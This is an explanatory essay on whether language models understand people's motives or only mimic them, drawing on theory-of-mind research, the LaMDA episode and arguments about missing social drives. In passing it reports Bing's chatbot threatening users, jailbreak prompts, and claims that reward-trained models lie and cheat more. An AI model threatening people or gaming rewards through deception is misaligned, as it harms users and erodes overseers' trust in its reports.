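# Do language models understand people or only mimic them? The debate over machine understanding of social and motivational cues

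## What the dispute is about

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text of their own. People write to them about tax forms and homework as well as quarrels, illnesses and fears, and the programs often respond to what a person wants or feels much as a considerate person would. Some researchers call this understanding, while others call it mimicry, meaning that the program produces the outward form of understanding without the states or processes that normally underlie it in people.

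A short message shows what there is to understand. Tom plans to spend the weekend away with friends. His partner, Maya, objects, they quarrel, and an hour later she writes to him, "Fine, do whatever you want." The message literally gives permission, but few people who have lived with someone would read it that way. Maya probably believes that Tom has already decided and that further objections won't count. She probably wants him to stay, or at least to ask again and mean it. She is hurt, angry, or just tired of arguing, and the right reply depends on which. She may also be counting on Tom to see that she doesn't mean what she wrote. He will make things worse if he takes her literally and replies, "Great, thanks, see you Sunday." He would respond to her motive by writing, "It doesn't sound fine, can I call you?"

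Perhaps Maya has thought it over and really doesn't mind. Tom can't tell from the words alone, so he has to go by the quarrel an hour ago, the curtness of "fine", and what she has meant by such messages before. These are social cues, meaning things in a person's words, tone or actions that others use to infer what that person thinks or feels. A motivational cue is one that shows what someone wants, fears or is trying to achieve.

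### Three questions

Suppose that someone now gives the whole exchange to a language model. Three questions come up, and the debate often runs them together.

- Can the model read people, that is, infer what they believe, want and feel? One could ask it why Maya wrote the message and what she hopes will happen next.
- Can it reproduce what people would say and do? One could ask it for Tom's next message and compare the result with what people in Tom's position really send.
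- Does it have any motives of its own? When it produces a kind reply to Maya, does anything in it want her to feel better, or want her to like it?

A model could read people well but reproduce their behavior poorly. For example, it could explain Maya's hurt correctly and then write a reply for Tom that is far more patient than people manage during a quarrel. The opposite is also possible. A table of the most common replies to "fine, do whatever you want" would reproduce the usual answers in about the right proportions without any inference about the people involved, much as an insurer can use tables to predict how many drivers will crash without understanding any particular driver.

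Motives are at least partly separable from both. A three-year-old has many wants and fears but is still poor at working out what other people believe. A swindler can read a widow's grief accurately without sharing it. But the swindler wants money, and no human case can show reading without motives, because every human reader has some. The argument from missing motives starts from this gap. According to this argument, a system with no drives of its own cannot truly understand or reproduce behaviour that springs from drives. That may be right, but it is a claim about how the three questions are connected, and it needs its own support.

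The ambiguity of "understand" obscures much of the dispute. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues propose that anyone who uses the word should say which system is supposed to understand which target, since understanding a programming language may differ from understanding a person. They also point out that researchers often leave unclear whether they consider good performance to be understanding or only evidence of it.

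### How a model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. The first stage of its training is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of mostly human writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". At each point in a text the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the token which really came next would have had a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the procedure lowers the sum of

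−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over all positions t. With natural logarithms, a token to which the network gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds about 4.6.

That formula has no term for beliefs, wishes or feelings, but they can still affect the result. Someone who has worked out that Maya is hurt can predict the next few messages better than someone who thinks she has given permission, so a network that somehow keeps track of her hurt will tend to get a lower sum. Training therefore rewards reading people wherever that helps prediction, but it equally rewards any simpler trick that predicts as well.

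Pretraining alone yields a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. After Maya's message, it might produce Tom's answer, a line of narration from a novel, or a forum post asking whether the relationship is over. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. Keller and Eisenmann describe three common forms. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests and suitable responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Reasoning training gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

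Post-training complicates the evidence on all three questions. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), chat interfaces and post-training encourage socially reassuring first-person replies, which strengthen the impression of a single subject with stable goals and feelings. So when an assistant answers Maya warmly, some of the warmth reflects what raters liked. Post-training may also make the assistant worse at imitating Tom than the base model was.

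The text itself contains a great deal about motives. Novelists state what their characters want and conceal. Advice columns print a message like Maya's together with the story behind it, strangers' guesses at what it meant, and sometimes a follow-up that shows who guessed right. Even where nobody names a motive, the text often records what the person did next. But the text doesn't include Maya's face, the two drafts she deleted, or the bad night's sleep that made her short-tempered. People also misdescribe their own motives, sometimes without knowing it, and seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted.

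Critics think language models lack the essential part of understanding. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that meaning depends on what a speaker intends to communicate, and that this intention lies outside the words. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, treats their paper as one of the clearest statements of the view that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, illustrate the critics' point with the example of a tickle. A model can use the word "tickle" correctly without ever having felt the sensation, whereas people know why a tickle makes us laugh because they have bodies.

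In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite position, arguing that language already contains generations of accumulated abstractions and that a powerful enough learner exposed to it will recover many of the conceptual and causal structures behind human thought. The tickle is a strong example for sensations, where the feeling is most of what there is to know, but it doesn't really answer their argument. Maya's hurt is a feeling too, but it also has causes and consequences that people often write about, and someone might know those well without knowing what the hurt is like.

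Researchers have to check case by case whether a model has learned such structure or a simpler trick. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, used such a trick to come close to human performance on a test of choosing which of two statements fits an argument. A research group found that single words such as "not" helped give away the right answer. When the researchers altered the test to remove these giveaways, BERT's results fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Keller and Eisenmann, however, warn against concluding too much from the simplicity of the training goal. They note that evolution's goals are also simple (survive, reproduce), and that organisms formed social bonds in pursuit of them. The comparison shows that a simple goal can lead to complicated inner workings, though not that this has happened in any given model.

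### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne task

Psychologists call the ability to read people "theory of mind". Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. They thought purpose or intention was the state people most commonly attribute to each other.

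Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videos of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. They stopped each video before he succeeded and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Their own interpretation was that she recognized what the man wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it.

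Premack and Woodruff also took seriously a rival explanation that is now familiar from the debate about language models. Perhaps Sarah had met similar situations before and merely picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence. The experiment could not rule this out. She might also have attributed a purpose to the man and then chosen what she would have done in his place. That would be a theory of mind for motives only, with no inference about what he knew. Premack and Woodruff thought association and theory of mind were compatible. They expected association to explain behaviour in familiar situations and theory of mind to explain it in new ones, so the novelty of a test matters a great deal for both chimpanzees and language models.

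The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, in which the person tested must predict what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the method in 1983. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) introduced the familiar version with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

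The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. A child who answers with the marble's real location will point to the box. Two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, check that the child followed and remembered the story. Of 27 typically developing preschoolers, with an average age of about four and a half, 23 passed. The study was testing an idea about autism, and 16 of its 20 autistic children pointed to where the marble really was. Every child got the control questions right, so a failure to follow or remember the story can't explain the wrong answers. Children usually begin to pass such tasks between the ages of three and five, a pattern for which Simply Psychology's *What Is Theory Of Mind In Psychology?* cites a meta-analysis of 178 studies.

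Predicting what Sally will do requires knowing both where she believes the marble is and that she wants it (Leslie, 2000). The task makes only the belief hard to work out, since the question itself mentions that Sally will look for her marble. With Maya's message, the reader mostly has to work out the desire. A child or model that reliably predicts Sally will look in the basket has therefore shown only part of the ability Tom needs.

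### From LaMDA to the surveys

The dispute reached the general public in June 2022, when the Washington Post published *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), about Blake Lemoine. After long conversations with LaMDA, a Google model built for dialogue, Lemoine had concluded that it was sentient, that is, able to feel. One of its replies mentioned "a very deep fear of being turned off". Lemoine said, "I know a person when I talk to it", a comment Live Science also quoted. Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality (Michigan Public, 2022) and later fired him. Almost all other specialists thought he was wrong, according to *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022). In terms of the three questions, LaMDA had reproduced what a person might say when asked about their fears, and Lemoine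 took this as proof of motives. Critics cited the Eliza effect, people's readiness to see a mind behind humanlike language, which is named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s. Rejecting Lemoine's conclusion about sentience did not settle whether such systems understand. Mitchell and Krakauer mention another researcher who became convinced through LaMDA that such systems, sentient or not, really do understand a wide range of concepts.

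*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other kinds of data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding even in principle, so some of those who believed that a model could learn to understand language from text doubted that a text-only test could measure that understanding.

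Mitchell and Krakauer made the survey's even split well known as a sign of how divided the field was. They reported 480 respondents, the number who completed the survey, but the published percentages come from the 327 who had recently published at least twice in the field. The survey organizers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should, so some of the disagreement may be about the word. Agreement also varied widely between groups, with 61% agreeing in the United States and 31% in Europe.

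That result predates ChatGPT and concerned what some future model could do. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) report a later survey, which did not repeat the question, in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. They collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from a broader group that included neuroscientists and cognitive scientists. Respondents ticked the abilities they considered lacking in current systems, and only 36% ticked language understanding. Højer and colleagues take this as a change since 2022, and opinion probably did move toward crediting models with understanding.

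The other 64% did not necessarily credit the systems with understanding. On the same list, 47% left embodiment unticked, and hardly any of them can have believed that ChatGPT has a body. Only 29% agreed that current systems are intelligent. The models have also changed a lot since January 2025. And both surveys were about understanding language, which leaves out most of what Tom has to work out about Maya.

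## The argument that models lack the motives behind social behaviour

When Tom reads "Fine, do whatever you want", his stomach may drop before he has worked out what the message means. He doesn't like Maya being hurt, he wants her to think well of him, and he also wants his weekend away, so his reply will come from some mixture of these wants. A language model that receives the same message has learned from a vast number of similar quarrels, but it has no body to react with and, as far as anyone can easily see, nothing it wants from the exchange. Many critics think this difference settles whether models understand people or only mimic them.

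Their argument takes different forms in different hands, but it has roughly three steps. (A drive is an inborn or learned motive that makes some outcomes rewarding in themselves, such as the wish to be liked.)

1. Drives cause human social behaviour.
2. A model trained on text acquires the traces that drives leave in text, and not the drives.
3. A system that lacks the drives cannot understand the behaviour they cause, or at least cannot reproduce it beyond familiar cases.

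The conclusion combines two claims, "cannot understand" and "cannot reproduce", which need quite different support. The first is mostly a claim about what understanding is. Suppose a model predicted every message between Tom and Maya for a year. A critic who thinks that understanding hurt requires the capacity to be hurt could accept the result and still deny that the model understood anything, but would need to justify using the word that way. The second claim is a forecast about performance, and a year of perfect predictions would refute it. To support it, the critic has to show that the traces lack some information needed for prediction, so that a system which has learned only the traces will make errors where that information matters.

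Tide tables show how prediction from patterns alone might fail. Someone can draw up a table from a harbour's past records and predict high water very well without knowing that the moon affects the tides. If engineers then dredge the harbour, the table goes wrong, because its maker knew the pattern but not what produced it. An oceanographer could calculate the new times using equations that describe how the water moves. To handle a new case, a predictor needs a good model of the cause, but doesn't need to contain the cause itself. Critics often overlook this difference when they conclude that language models have no working model of drives because they have no drives.

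### Where motives come from

Few people dispute that motives lie behind most social behaviour. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has tried to use neuroscience to explain how. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes the brain as a learning system with built-in rewards. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are deep and evolutionarily old parts of the brain, send signals that mark what is happening as good or bad. Byrnes calls these circuits "innate drives" and thinks there are probably dozens. He distinguishes them from desires, which people learn. A concept that is active in someone's mind just before a reward comes to seem good in itself, but only for as long as it keeps predicting reward.

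Byrnes proposes that a single circuit accounts for much of social life. Its effects depend on whether someone sees another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that other person is thinking about them at the time. While Tom sees Maya as a friend, her unhappiness feels bad to him (Byrnes calls this sympathy reward), and so does the thought that she is unhappy with him in particular (approval reward). During the quarrel, he may briefly see her as an enemy. Her discomfort is then satisfying (schadenfreude reward), and he feels like picking a fight (provocation reward).

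Sympathy has some unflattering consequences. Because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to witness, helping brings relief, but so does looking away, or deciding that the friend is really fine, unimportant, or an enemy after all. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things. They probably don't often write that they are doing them.

The neuron groups in this account are hypothetical, and the details may well be wrong, but the argument from missing motives depends only on the general claim that social behaviour comes from some such source. One challenge to that claim is that people seem to learn much of their social behaviour by copying. Il Foglio's *What if AI didn’t want to destroy us* (2026) draws on Adam Smith to describe morality as an imitative process, in which people pick up ways of deciding from those they live among, and likens this to the way a language model learns from accumulated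 cases. If that is right, the way a model learns looks less alien. But Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that people imitate because they want to. A teenager whose hero takes up skateboarding is more likely to start skateboarding, and one who sees somebody he despises do it is less likely to. Copying therefore depends on drives too. It is a stretch to say that a toddler picks up her parents' grammar because she wants to, but Byrnes is probably right about the behaviour at issue here, such as being kind or saving face.

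Johannes Jaeger, who writes about biology and philosophy, traces motives back to single cells. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that only living things set their own goals, because only living things make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, which the cell uses to build its membrane and the pumps that move substances through it. The pumps keep the fluid inside the cell at the composition that proteins need to fold into working shapes. Each process depends on the others, and if they stop, the cell dies. So a cell has a goal that nobody gave it, to keep going, and a bacterium that swims towards food is acting on its own behalf. A program acts on behalf of whoever wrote it or runs it, and even a language model's task of completing text is set from outside.

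Andreas Matthias objects in Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* that soldiers, police officers and most employees also act on other people's instructions, with no intrinsic need to do the particular thing they do. This raises the question of how much it matters where a goal came from. But the comparison only partly holds, because a soldier obeys for motives of his own, such as fear of punishment, a desire for his comrades' respect, or a need for the pay. Jaeger would say that a program has no such underlying motives.

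It is less clear what this implies about performance. Jaeger grants that algorithms may emulate particular cognitive tasks well enough to outdo people, so in his view a system that cannot be an agent may still reproduce some of what agents do. But he also lists seven marks of general intelligence and holds that algorithms cannot deal with four of them, including common sense and ambiguity. This looks doubtful even for the models of his own day. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and asked what broke. LaMDA picked the bottle. When he said that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, it picked the violin. According to Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, no page on the web had described these particular accidents. Jaeger could call the answers mimicry, but mimicry would then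 be enough to resolve an ambiguous "it".

### What survives in text

The cognitive scientists Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann think that very little of the drives behind people's actions gets into what they write. They belong to the enactive school, which treats thinking and talking as things that living bodies do to keep themselves and their relationships going. In *Large Models of What?* (2024), they compare language to a river and training data to water taken from it, which is no longer the river however large the sample. Tone, gesture, hesitation and the things people deliberately leave unsaid are mostly missing from the record, and so, they say, is what motivated people to speak.

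Birhane and McGann name three features of human language that models lack. The first is embodiment. Speakers have bodies whose needs give them reasons to talk, and when words fail they can fall back on experiences they have both had. The second is participation. Speakers steer a conversation together and repair it as they go. In one study that Birhane and McGann cite, people asked each other for clarification every 84 seconds on average. The third is precariousness. Speakers, unlike a language model, always have something at stake, if only their standing with each other, and dealing with that risk keeps the conversation moving.

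Byrnes draws a similar contrast from how learning works. During pretraining, observing that the next letter is "a" directly makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. He argues that nothing like this can happen in a brain. A person predicts Maya's words as sounds arriving at the ear but speaks by sending commands to the throat and mouth, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. So a person needs a motive to imitate, whereas a pretrained model imitates without one. If Tom and a model wrote the same kind words to Maya, Tom would write them because he wanted something, while the model would write them because people write such words in such contexts.

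But Byrnes only partly supports the critics' case. Jaeger sides firmly with those who call language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch phrases together without reference to meaning. Byrnes rejects that label in the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) and credits models with deep as well as wide understanding. He also thinks that when a model learns human-like behaviour from text, human-like desires and beliefs "come along for the ride", because they underlie the behaviour. So he accepts that drives cause social behaviour and that models imitate in an inhuman way, but he doesn't draw the critics' conclusion.

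Agüera y Arcas gives a reason why a model might acquire the drives, or something that stands in for them. In a dialogue, each speaker notices when the other is inconsistent. To stay consistent, a speaker has to keep track of the listener, what the listener thinks of the speaker, and so on. He means modelling people in general, which obviously includes their motives. If a network has learned to work out what Maya is after, it has something that step 2 leaves out. Like the oceanographer, who has more than a list of past tides, the network has more than the traces of a drive, but it doesn't have the drive itself.

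Whether any given network has learned this or a shortcut is a separate question. Agüera y Arcas also gave LaMDA a Sally-Anne task with a pair of glasses in place of the marble. LaMDA answered correctly, but it could have learned the answer from the many versions of that task on the web. In an interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT about his 2025 book, Agüera y Arcas goes further and argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever does the predicting, so language models are really intelligent. That may be a good definition, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular model keeps track of Maya's hurt.

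Training text can change how a model behaves as well as what it can describe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding more documents about aligned behaviour (behaviour in keeping with what people want from an AI system) to the training text reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it. This tendency isn't a drive in Byrnes's sense, since nothing in the result suggests that good behaviour is rewarding to the model. Still, "traces" seems too weak a word for such a large effect on behaviour.

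### Rewards in post-training

Post-training gives a more direct reason to doubt that models lack drives. The innate drives Byrnes describes work by sending reward signals. Developers also train assistants with reward signals, so this training may already supply what models are said to lack.

Byrnes thinks that, at least for the models he was writing about, post-training mostly selects among patterns the model already has. He illustrates this with invented but plausible numbers. Suppose a model has to write a difficult mathematical proof. Before any training, its chance of producing the right text is 1 in 10⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 1 in 1,000, training on people's ratings to 1 in 100, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30%. The last two stages make all the practical difference, but on a logarithmic scale pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement (47 of roughly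 49.5 powers of ten). By the same reasoning, if raters like warmth, post-training makes the model draw more often on the warm people in its training text, rather than creating warmth from nothing. Byrnes adds that this may stop being true if developers scale up training on checkable problems far enough.

People also receive rewards throughout their lives, and a desire that no longer leads to any reward fades. A model usually stops receiving reward signals after training, when developers fix its weights. What it keeps from post-training is more like a habit that was once rewarded than a motive. But the two can look very similar from outside, and the line between them isn't sharp in people either.

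It also matters what is rewarded. Il Foglio borrows another distinction from Smith and concludes that a system trained on recorded human approval learns to be praised rather than to be praiseworthy. This is a fair point, but it only weakly separates models from people, because the wish for approval is one of the main social drives on Byrnes's list. If post-training gives a model something like a craving for good ratings, it has given the model something like a human motive, though a less admirable one. Training on checkable problems rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes mentions reports from heavy users that models trained this way lie and cheat more. So even if rewards give models motives, these may have little in common with the ones that make Tom pick up the phone.

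### Whether understanding takes caring

Several philosophers think a machine's lack of motives affects whether it can understand. John Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers don't give a damn. He argued that only a being that cares about who it is can follow stories, because they depend on guilt, folly and self-respect. Alva Noë similarly calls the human animal "a creature of disturbance", as Luka Zurkic quotes him in Daily Philosophy, and argues that without disturbance there are no goals, no language and no care. Computers, he says, "don't have concerns of their own". In *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, Chemero (2023) likewise insists that a science of cognition has to deal with embodied, social animals.

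According to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, to care is to separate what matters from what doesn't, and what we care about draws our attention. The column also argues that a promise binds the person who makes it. When Tom writes "I'll be home by six", Maya can hold him to it. A model can predict the same words without committing itself to anything, and if it causes damage, people blame its designers.

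This argument combines two ideas. One is that caring directs attention. Tom notices how curt "fine" is because he has something to lose, while a stranger reading over his shoulder might miss it. But if caring helps by picking out the details that matter, another process might pick them out too. Pretraining may do so, because the curtness helps to predict what comes next. The other idea is that caring is part of what understanding means. No test of performance could count against that. Agüera y Arcas replies that nobody knows how to tell real understanding from fake, and that until someone does, we should stop talking about fake understanding. That goes a little too far, since people do distinguish a student who has grasped a proof from one who has memorised it. But they do so by asking further questions, which a model can answer too.

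Promising is different, because a system could know what it means to bind itself and still fail to do it. The philosopher Grace Helton draws this kind of distinction carefully in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (2026), a guest post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog. She argues that friendship requires each friend to care about the other for the other's sake, and to be disposed to act on that care. She allows that a chatbot's reassuring words can comfort someone, but thinks the chatbot doesn't care, because it lacks consciousness, passions and deep values. She also thinks it can't be cared for for its own sake, because it has interests only in the sense that a swimming pool does, which is in good condition when people can swim in it.

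One reader asked Helton how she could be confident that models have no desires. She replied that desire probably requires feelings, pleasures and pains, and that complicated learning isn't enough. The human visual system, for example, learns and weighs probabilities, but nobody credits it with desires. The comparison is helpful, although chatbots, unlike the visual system, can talk about what they would like. Helton mentions that some theorists credit models with understanding and beliefs. She calls this controversial, but doesn't need to settle it because her conclusion is about friendship. If Helton is right, Maya would be wrong to take a chatbot for a friend, but the chatbot might still have read her message correctly.

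### Reading minds by theory and by simulation

People often understand motives they don't share. Byrnes imagines someone without social drives who sees a man standing in a queue. The onlooker learns that the man wants ice cream, that people queue to get it, and that nobody minds, all without feeling sorry for him or wanting to join him. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets want and believe in order to kill them. Byrnes also mentions psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about other people but only taught them to fake it better, which suggests that the psychopaths could learn what caring looks like without starting to care.

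But all of these people want something, as does the swindler who reads a widow's grief. The hunter has no sympathy for the deer, but he has been hungry and afraid. Agüera y Arcas's example of Helen Keller has the same limitation. Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote that pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze. She built her sense of colour from what other people said about it, but also from touch and warmth, which she knew at first hand. Someone can clearly do without one sense or one drive, but whether a mind-reader can do without any drives depends on how mind-reading works. Psychologists and philosophers have two rival accounts of this.

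One account is that people understand each other by applying a theory. They know a large number of generalisations, most of which they could never list, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, that hurt people often pretend not to care, and that "fine" after a quarrel seldom means fine. Tom applies these to what he knows about Maya and infers what she feels. He doesn't need to have the motives the theory describes, just as a vet can know that plastic bags frighten horses without being frightened of them. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom Agüera y Arcas quotes, gives the example of a ventriloquist's puppet. When the puppet looks around, the audience's brains automatically build a model of what it is attending to, and the model works even though the puppet isn't attending to anything. If mind-reading works like this, a system without drives could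 in principle do it as well as anyone, provided that its training text contains enough to learn the theory from.

The other account is that people put themselves in someone else's place. Tom sets his own situation aside, pretends that he has been left behind for the weekend, and attributes his reaction to Maya. The novelist George Saunders describes revising a story in this way. He imitates himself reading it for the first time, rather than imagining another reader, and assumes that what bores him will bore her. Premack and Woodruff similarly suggested that Sarah the chimpanzee might have chosen what she would have done in the man's position. Simulation relies on people's own motives. It also explains the familiar mistake of assuming that others want what we would want ourselves.

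If people can only read minds by simulation, a system without drives seems to lack something it needs to do the same. But describing Maya's situation to a base model and letting it continue in her voice is also a way of putting something in her place and seeing how it responds. This requires the model to turn situations into reactions as a person's mind would, which it could do without having motives of its own, so the question is how well it does this.

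Many researchers now think that people understand others both by applying a theory of how minds work and by simulating them in their own minds, which suggests where a system without drives would struggle most. Theory seems good enough for working out who knows what, or which of two outcomes someone prefers. It is much worse for judging quantities, such as how badly a remark will sting or how long it takes before an apology is welcome, so people consult their own reactions instead. A model that got the beliefs in a story right but misjudged the strength of the feelings would fit the simulation account well.

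### Different causes, same behaviour

One objection to the claim that models cannot reproduce social behaviour is that different causes can have the same effect. Birhane and McGann compare language models to aircraft. They say that we learn nothing important about how hummingbirds fly from an airliner, and that we likewise shouldn't take a model's output for the same phenomenon as human language. But airliners do fly, although they can't hover in front of flowers, and anyone who knew how each stays in the air could have predicted that difference. Their own comparison therefore supports an expectation that model and human behaviour will agree over a wide range and differ in particular places.

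Birhane and McGann's best candidate for such a place is algospeak. Social media companies automatically suppress posts containing certain words, so users who want to discuss death, sex or mental health have invented replacements, such as "unalive" for "dead", "accountants" for sex workers and "leg booty" for LGBT+. For Birhane and McGann, algospeak shows all three features of human language. People are desperate enough to talk about these subjects that they will change the language to do it. A new word succeeds only if a community takes it up. And people can guess what it means because they share experiences outside the text. A language model can adopt such words when it encounters them, and might swap words if prompted in the right way. But Birhane and McGann doubt that it would ever do so spontaneously, to continue a conversation that mattered to it.

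"Unalive" is a good example because the posts contain the word but not the pressure that produced it, which came from the filter and from people's need to talk. Still, it shows less than it seems to about whether a model could reproduce the behaviour. On their account, the model lacks any urgency of its own, but their concession about word-swapping suggests that it could comply if a user supplied the urgency by asking for a way to get a message past a filter. Training could supply pressure too. If developers penalised certain words while still rewarding the message, a model might well drift towards substitutes without anyone feeling any urgency.

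Byrnes gives a more general reason to expect differences. Imitation covers only the cases in the data, and beyond them the learner may not generalise as a person would. He mentions Bing's chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023, and jailbreaks, which are odd prompts that get a model to abandon its usual behaviour. The data are also a skewed sample of human behaviour, since much of what people write is fiction. These points make failure likely in unfamiliar cases, but they don't show that missing drives are the cause, because a learner with drives would also generalise badly from a skewed sample.

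### Three predictions

The argument is most useful where it leads to predictions that could turn out false, and it leads to at least three about language models.

If models learn only from the traces people leave in writing, they should do badly where motives don't get written down. The column in Communications of the ACM argues that people are mostly unaware of their tacit background knowledge, so they can't write about it, and a system that learns from writing is unlikely to infer it. One could look for such failures in the ways of avoiding a friend's suffering that Byrnes describes. But people can reveal a motive without stating it. A man may never write in his diary that he is avoiding his dying father, yet record a new excuse every Sunday for not visiting. A model trained on many such diaries might learn the pattern, as a perceptive reader would. A proper test therefore needs behaviour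 that people neither explain nor describe in passing, in situations too new or too obscure for the training text to cover. If models did about as well there as on much-discussed situations like Maya's, that would seriously weaken this version of the argument.

If the argument is right, models should also go wrong over long stretches of behaviour. Drives persist. Tom will want Maya's good opinion next week and next month, and that desire connects actions whose descriptions have no words in common. A system that produces one plausible continuation after another has no lasting desire of this kind. Birhane and McGann print a ChatGPT exchange from April 2023 in which each answer makes sense but the conversation as a whole doesn't, though many newer models have come out since. Even LaMDA could keep up a pretence for a while. After telling Agüera y Arcas that it liked Crete, it went on preferring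 Crete when he offered another island. Byrnes makes a more exact prediction. He thinks that language models are good at imitating Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but bad at imitating how Joe changes over that month, at least for a subject outside the training data. A model with a poor memory would fail in much the same way as one without motives. To tell the two apart, one would have to give the model full notes on everything that had happened so far and see whether its Tom still behaved less and less like the real one.

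Finally, if models lack social motives, they should know what matters to people without being moved by it. A model might explain exactly why Maya needs a phone call, yet be no more inclined to bring one about than if she had mentioned the weather. Kind wording is poor evidence of social motives because post-training rewards it. A better test would compare what a model says about someone's interests when asked with what it does about them when the task doesn't mention them and ignoring them would be easier. A consistent gap would support the claim that models lack social drives, but it wouldn't show that they misread people, since a good swindler also understands people's interests without acting on them.

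## What would count as understanding

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far a dropped object will fall in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of test questions right. The other uses Newton's formula, d = ½gt², and gets only 76% right, because the formula leaves out air resistance. They point out that two scientists could agree on all these facts and still disagree about which program understands falling objects better. One might equate understanding with scoring well, while the other might prefer the program that captures how distance depends on time.

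Disputes about whether a language model understands Maya often take the same form, but they aren't only about a word. As Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, observes, most people who deny that AI can really think go on to infer a lot from this, above all that it will fail when it has to reason its way through an unfamiliar case. Whether that follows depends on what they meant by thinking or understanding. People commonly use five standards, on which a system understands people if:

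- treating it as though it understands them predicts its behaviour well
- it has a working model of how beliefs and desires together cause actions
- the right kind of process inside it produces its answers
- its words have the right connection to the people and things they are about
- it can feel what people feel, or cares about them

### Treating the system as if it understands

Someone who sees a woman running towards a bus stop will assume that she wants to catch the bus, and can then predict, without knowing anything about her brain, that she will wave to the driver. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. It means treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do what would be sensible given them. The bus stop example comes from *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023), which applies the idea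 to AI.

Like Premack and Woodruff, van Dijk and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can observe another person's mental states, among which they count understanding. Tom credits Maya with beliefs and wishes because this helps him anticipate what she will do and get on with her. If crediting a model with mental states helps people predict what it will do and explain its mistakes, they have the same justification for doing so. This is the best argument for a behavioural standard, since people already judge each other by behaviour. But van Dijk and colleagues accept that scientists may want more, because a description that works in conversation may not fit what researchers know about brains or networks.

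To meet this standard, a model has to keep responding as something that understood people would, even when small changes to a situation change the right answer. It should read "Fine, do whatever you want" differently if Maya sends it with a laughing face after an argument about pizza toppings. Its answers also have to be reasonably consistent. *Explainability Through Systematicity* argues that people can make sense of a model as having beliefs only if it at least seems to strive for consistency. Striving, in the paper's sense, means tending to give answers that fit together and to correct those that don't, and it doesn't require desires.

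Fluent writing isn't enough to show understanding. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of language ability. Formal competence is getting the language itself right, such as knowing that English allows "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence is using language to get things done, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and social skill. The two are separable in people. The brain areas that process language don't respond reliably when someone reasons about other people's mental states, and some people who have lost nearly all their language to a stroke can still handle complicated social situations. So a graceful reply to Maya shows formal competence but not necessarily anything more. In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged models to be nearly human in formal English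 but patchy in functional competence. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the distinction is still useful. It is hard to test, though, because researchers can't give a text-only model a test without words, as they can when they give a patient without language a game of chess.

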